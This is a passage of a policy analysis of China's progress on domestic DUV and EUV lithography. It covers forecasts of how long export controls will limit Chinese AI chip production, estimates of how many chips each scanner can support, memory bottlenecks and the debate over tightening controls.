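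- **Numbers.** In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng expected to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. The figure could be a higher target for the same machines, or it could describe a separate production line.
- **Ownership.** The Financial Times described Yuliangsheng as a company building its own machine, while Reuters' source said Aishengna had incorporated its teams. A third account, from the Chinese site ICRANK in January 2026, has SMEE transferring its front-end lithography business to Yuliangsheng and keeping only next-generation research, including EUV. "Front-end" here means making the chips themselves, as opposed to packaging them.

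Neither Aishengna nor any of the three chipmakers appears to have confirmed a delivery by early December 2026. But the Financial Times reported in September that fabs including SMIC had bought domestic scanners for testing while still using ASML's for production, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Most likely, a handful of Chinese immersion scanners are in fabs and none is in high-volume manufacturing.

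"Mass production" in these reports refers to the toolmaker's output of machines, which is a poor guide to chip production. JPMorgan's analysts wrote that making a few machines is different from making ones that maintain their yield, overlay and throughput over thousands of wafer runs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, made a similar point about running them around the clock for a year (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so 20 domestic ones in 2027 would still be a large addition if they worked as well as ASML's. Lin expects them to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

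### Foreign parts and Huawei's role

Most of the parts in the new machines are Chinese, but some of the hardest to make are foreign. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), summarising The Information, says some critical components still come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said the lenses could be obtained second-hand in China, but second-hand lenses would be an unreliable supply for building 20 machines a year.

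Fabs using domestic scanners would also still depend on imported chemicals. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the photoresist used in ArF immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japan could therefore still restrict fabs' photoresist supply after China had replaced imported scanners.

Huawei is trying to bring these pieces together. Lin describes its role in the DUV effort as "project management", which includes funding the suppliers and persuading fabs to try domestic machines. Huawei is testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own production lines. Its venture arm, Habo, has invested in RSLaser and in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics maker that might one day replace Zeiss. In 2023 a Huawei-backed fund bought 37% of Zhiqi for about $15 million, a small sum for a company with such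 a difficult task. Zhiqi's former parent, Castech, sells to both Huawei and ASML.

Huawei is connected to Yuliangsheng through SiCarrier, a Shenzhen-based company that owns shares in Yuliangsheng. The Financial Times has reported that SiCarrier has close technical and business ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. Huawei's influence worries other Chinese companies, according to the policy journal American Affairs, which describes pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML scanners beyond their intended limits. Yields were often low and inconsistent as a result. SMIC might hesitate to depend on Huawei for its scanners too.

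### How much of its lithography equipment China makes

Lithography's localisation rate depends heavily on which machines are counted. In immersion DUV it was zero in 2024, because ASML and Nikon held the whole world market. In i-line, SMEE had 4% of the world market. If it sold all of those machines in China, and China bought about a third of the world's i-line tools, SMEE supplied about 12% of Chinese purchases. Including AMIES's packaging steppers would raise the rate further, though fabs can't use them to print transistors.

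Whether the localisation rate is measured in units or money matters more in lithography than in etch, because an immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars and a packaging stepper far less. The rate also counts purchases rather than use. If Aishengna sells 20 scanners in 2027, the rate will jump even if all of them are still in testing, and any of them with a Zeiss lens will count as fully Chinese.

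### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed it in December 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the project. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced systems are about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

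The team obtained many parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediaries to hide the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. About 100 recent graduates take apart EUV and DUV components and try to reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus if they succeed. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. SiCarrier reportedly has its own EUV project, code-named "Mount Everest", but it is unclear how the two projects are related.

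Optics are the prototype's main weakness. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. Zeiss takes months to make mirrors for ASML's machines. The Chinese team relies on a state institute in Changchun, whose optics worked well enough to get the prototype running but still need a lot of refinement.

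The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to commercial production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines from 2006, but the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing which of ASML's approaches succeeded.

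Because so much light is lost on the way to the wafer, the source has to be very powerful. ASML's sources deliver roughly 600 W. They fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype source of 15 W. At that power, exposing a wafer would take about 40 times as long as with ASML's source. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Ahn suggests that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington and its allies that the controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

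TrendForce relayed an earlier report that Huawei was testing EUV components in Dongguan, with a source that uses an electrical discharge to help create the plasma. Trial production was supposed to begin in the second quarter of 2025 and full-scale manufacturing in 2026, a schedule that has already proved too optimistic. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on generating EUV light with a particle accelerator instead, and have reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

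Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that besides being powerful enough, a useful source must be reliable and avoid generating too much contamination, which in a tin-based source can coat the mirrors. ASML's sources produced only about 10 W in 2011 and did not reach 250 W until 2017.

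## Estimates of how long the controls will limit Chinese AI chips

No Chinese scanner is yet making chips in volume, so estimates of how long the controls will hold have to extrapolate from prototypes and announcements. The most explicit is a June 2026 estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It takes a Chinese starting date and adds the time ASML and its customers needed to develop each technology. This suggests that Chinese immersion DUV scanners that can make 7 nm chips will reach commercial-scale use in the mid-2030s, and EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips in the late 2030s or later.

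### Adding ASML's development times to Chinese dates

The forecast uses two methods. One counts from when an industry began working on the technology. The other matches the best Chinese machine to an old ASML machine and counts forward from there.

| Milestone | Chinese start | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30: first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2032 |
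| | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 27: ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2038 |
| | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8: ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
| | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 11: ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 23: EUV LLC research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2038 |
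| | Huawei and others step up EUV work, 2021 | 23: the same | 2044 |
| | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12: ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2037 |
| | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 14: ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2039 |

The project takes the midpoint of each pair as its median. Both methods then give about 2035 for DUV. For EUV, the first gives 2041 and the second 2038. The agreement on DUV is only limited support for that date, because both methods rely on ASML's history and three of the four dates come from counting to the same TSMC launch. The ranges reflect doubt about which dates to use, but not the chance that China will develop faster or slower than ASML did, so they are not confidence intervals.

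Some of the starting dates are debatable. SMEE began almost from scratch in 2002, whereas the 1988 research tool was a working machine from Nikon, and ASML grew out of earlier research at Philips. Counting from China's second lithography programme in 2008 would move the estimate from 2032 to 2038. The second method depends on how good the Chinese prototype is, and nobody outside the project has published measurements of it.

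Estimates based on ASML's history could be too short or too long. They could be too short because Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV and never made it profitable, and ASML's history alone doesn't show how often such projects fail. They could be too long because ASML's pace depended partly on its customers' needs. No chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2007, so ASML didn't spend all of the next 8 to 11 years on problems a Chinese team would have to solve again. A team that aims directly for a machine like the NXT:1980Di might also skip some of the models in between.

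### What a follower gains and lacks

Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and a Chinese team can start with tin. They can also read ASML's public patents. *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (Raaijmakers, 2026) gives the example of bubbles in the water of an immersion scanner. The first wafers from ASML's prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and one patented remedy was a curtain of carbon dioxide that steadied the water.

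Much of the remaining knowledge is in people's heads. The seven experts in CSET's 2021 survey rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and foreign machines to inspect put together. People in the Shenzhen EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hackers from China have also broken into ASML's systems several times.

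State money also reduces the need for a business case, which ASML's suppliers required before they invested in EUV. China's main chip fund has about $48 billion in its third phase and an explicit brief to support lithography. AI may also help by writing some of the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Engineers would still have to build optics and run wafers, and AI Futures Project treats the size of the gain as a major uncertainty.

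China's main weaknesses are its suppliers and fabs. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, including Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both of which led their fields before EUV. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state institutes and have little experience of commercial production. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep EUV development going. SMIC is a much smaller partner than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's low yields on advanced chips also leave fewer good wafers for testing a new scanner.

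These weaknesses matter more for EUV, because China has no commercial EUV machines to study and no Chinese fab has run one. In immersion DUV, Chinese engineers have ASML machines to take apart and years of experience operating them. China may therefore develop DUV machines somewhat faster than ASML did, but there is less reason to expect a faster pace in EUV.

### What the July 2026 reports change

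The start of production reported in July 2026 barely changes the DUV dates. AI Futures Project already expected Yuliangsheng to offer a machine in 2027 similar to ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009. ASML took six years to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years later. Counting from 2027 gives 2033 for a machine like the NXT:1980Di and 2036 for 7 nm production, the same dates as before.

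The reports would justify earlier dates if the machines proved better than the NXT:1950i, or if fabs began using them to process thousands of wafers. Raaijmakers, who founded the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, thinks the five machines planned for 2026 are most likely working prototypes that print a few wafers an hour. He has no measurements, but notes that Chinese sources almost never report throughput and that accuracy falls as the wafer moves faster.

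In a March 2026 article, senior Chinese industry figures, including executives of Naura and YMTC, proposed modest targets for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They called for stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. Large-scale 7 nm production would come later, which fits the early part of AI Futures Project's range.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Other forecasts seem to disagree sharply with these dates, but they mostly concern different events.

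| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | Immersion DUV in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Immersion DUV in large-scale use at 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government target and Reuters' sources, December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 or 2030 |
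| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable EUV machine | After 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | EUV in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

UBS based its view on patents for light sources and lasers, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Patents are weak evidence of how well a machine runs. Still, if Chinese lithography is at ASML's 2004 level, as UBS judges, then at ASML's pace it would match the NXT:1950i in 2031, the end of UBS's range for immersion DUV, and the NXT:1980Di in 2037, which is within AI Futures Project's range for 7 nm. ASML took about 15 years from 2004 to mass-produce EUV machines, so at the same pace China would do so in about 2041, which is consistent with both forecasts.

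TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes high-volume production of DUV scanners, not of chips. UBS's wording leaves room for doubt about whether this will happen at all.

Patel's term "pre-commercial" EUV is even looser, since it could describe ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. In 2024 ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind, but he didn't say when it would catch up. CSET asked its experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is much harder to achieve than one useful machine. In Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho considers a one-off Chinese EUV demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing within a decade unlikely.

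One real disagreement remains about how quickly a fab can move a Chinese immersion scanner from 28 nm work to 7 nm. Overlay and throughput data from a customer would help settle it.

### From scanners to AI chips

A rough calculation shows how many AI chips one scanner can support. It rests on six assumptions.

1. The scanner processes 275 wafers an hour, the rating that de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, give for that ASML model.
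2. It runs at this rate for 75% of the year. This is a guess, equal to about 4,950 exposures a day.
3. Each 7 nm wafer needs 54 immersion exposures, ASML's 2016 figure for a process without EUV.
4. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies (individual pieces of silicon) of 400 mm². That is roughly the size Epoch AI, a research group, gives for the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026.
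5. About 35% of the dies work. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70% for a phone chip of 137 mm², and the same density of defects gives 35% at 400 mm². SMIC does not publish its yields.
6. Each AI chip uses two dies, and packaging spoils none.

The scanner makes about 1.8 million exposures a year (275 × 8,760 × 0.75). At 54 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 33,500 wafers. Each wafer yields about 50 working dies, or 25 chips, so one scanner supports roughly 840,000 AI chips a year. The table repeats the calculation for two slower machines, one at 100 wafers an hour, which Raaijmakers considers the commercial minimum, and one at five, to represent his "handful".

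| Wafers per hour | 7 nm wafers a year | AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | 33,500 | 840,000 |
| 100 | 12,200 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 600 | 15,000 |

The lower rows overstate what the Chinese machines could produce, because they assume the machines are as reliable as ASML's and accurate enough for 7 nm multipatterning. The number of exposures is also uncertain. In 2014 an ASML executive predicted 34, according to a report quoted in the forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*, and using that figure would raise every result by about 60%. If the yield were half the assumed level, the number of chips would also fall by half.

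China's capacity at 7 nm and similar nodes is below 20,000 wafers a month, according to All About Industries' *Chinese chip companies plan deep expansion of modern manufacturing technologies*, which cites Nikkei Asia. About seven ASML scanners could handle that volume. The 20 Chinese machines planned for 2027 could also handle it if each processed 100 wafers an hour, but at five an hour they would produce only about 1,000 wafers a month. Chinese chipmakers reportedly want to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, which would take 36 ASML scanners. Their 2030 goal of 500,000 a month would take about 180.

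### Memory runs out first

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output that year equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrives at 4% for 2026, using what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, and projects 2% for 2027. Both estimates compare chip specifications, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the gap wider in practice.

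At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million chips need 60,000 wafers, and two ASML scanners could expose more than that in a year. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM can supply only 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. One ASML scanner could therefore print processors for more than three times as many chips as Chinese-made HBM can supply.

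SemiAnalysis similarly projects, according to The Decoder, that the memory maker CXMT's HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity. But both are consistent with Huawei's decision to give one version of the Ascend 950 slower memory, apparently because it could not get enough HBM.

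The memory shortage is partly a result of equipment controls. The United States restricts the deposition tools that fill the vertical connections between HBM's stacked dies, and CXMT also needs scanners to make the dies.

Lithography already limits how good each Chinese chip can be. Nvidia can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, uses EUV. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it produced in 2028 would still be about 1% of Nvidia's.

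The supply of scanners could limit the number of chips later. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so at 25 chips per wafer, this would take roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month and require 29 to 43 ASML scanners. Later designs may need somewhat less silicon for the same performance, but production would still require several times China's current advanced capacity.

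### Stockpiles and second-hand parts

China can increase AI chip production without waiting for domestic scanners. Some fabs can still buy the NXT:1980Di under Dutch licences, and China already has about 180 DUV machines that it imported from 2021 to 2024. Many of these make mature chips or memory, and some may be dry scanners. Even a fraction of them could produce far more AI chips than Huawei makes now, provided the fabs had the other tools they need and could raise their yields.

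Fabs have also spent two years unofficially upgrading older ASML machines with outside engineers and grey-market parts, partly to prepare for a ban on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026).

Stockpiled chips and memory will run out sooner. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stock in 2026. Smuggling could replace some of it, but even smuggling in ten times the domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

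### Whether to tighten the controls

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to stop sales and servicing of immersion scanners. The calculation above suggests that a servicing ban would matter more for AI chips in the near term, because China already owns enough scanners for several times its current output. A sales ban would mainly limit expansion later in the decade. How fast a servicing ban would work depends on how well Chinese engineers can maintain ASML machines and find parts, which is uncertain. A servicing ban would also give fabs a stronger reason to try domestic scanners. The bill as introduced targeted SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, the first intended buyers of the Chinese machine.

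CFR argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot make enough chips to compensate for their weaker performance. Opponents of tighter rules could use the same figures to argue that if Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's computing power while Dutch companies still service Chinese fabs, the existing limits on memory and EUV may already account for most of the shortfall.

ASML wants to keep selling to China and argues that a cut-off would push the country to replace its machines sooner. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the restrictions looked increasingly economically motivated, according to TNW. The replacement argument has some merit, because fabs have little reason to try Chinese scanners while they can buy from ASML. But Beijing is already funding a replacement, and each NXT:1980Di scanner sold in the meantime could support the production of hundreds of thousands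 of AI chips a year.

ASML also has a commercial interest, though it is shrinking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to about 20% in 2026, while the company raised its overall sales forecast.

If UBS is right about immersion DUV, the Dutch government's power to withhold those machines will lose much of its value within two to five years. Supporters of a ban can argue that the Netherlands should therefore use that power now, while opponents can reply that a ban would damage relations between allies for a short delay. AI Futures Project's dates strengthen the case for a ban, because they imply that it could limit the number of 7 nm chips until the mid-2030s.

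The controls can also be judged as a way to delay China, and the value of that delay depends on when the most capable AI systems arrive. If the decisive advances come before about 2030, the limits on HBM and EUV will probably still be in force, and China will have far less computing power than the United States. If they come around 2040, China may have its own EUV machines, and the controls will have given it a reason to build them. In either case, national totals of computing power are an imperfect guide, because a government could concentrate a small supply on one laboratory. Rapid progress in AI could also speed up Chinese work on lithography, which would make dates based on ASML's history too late.
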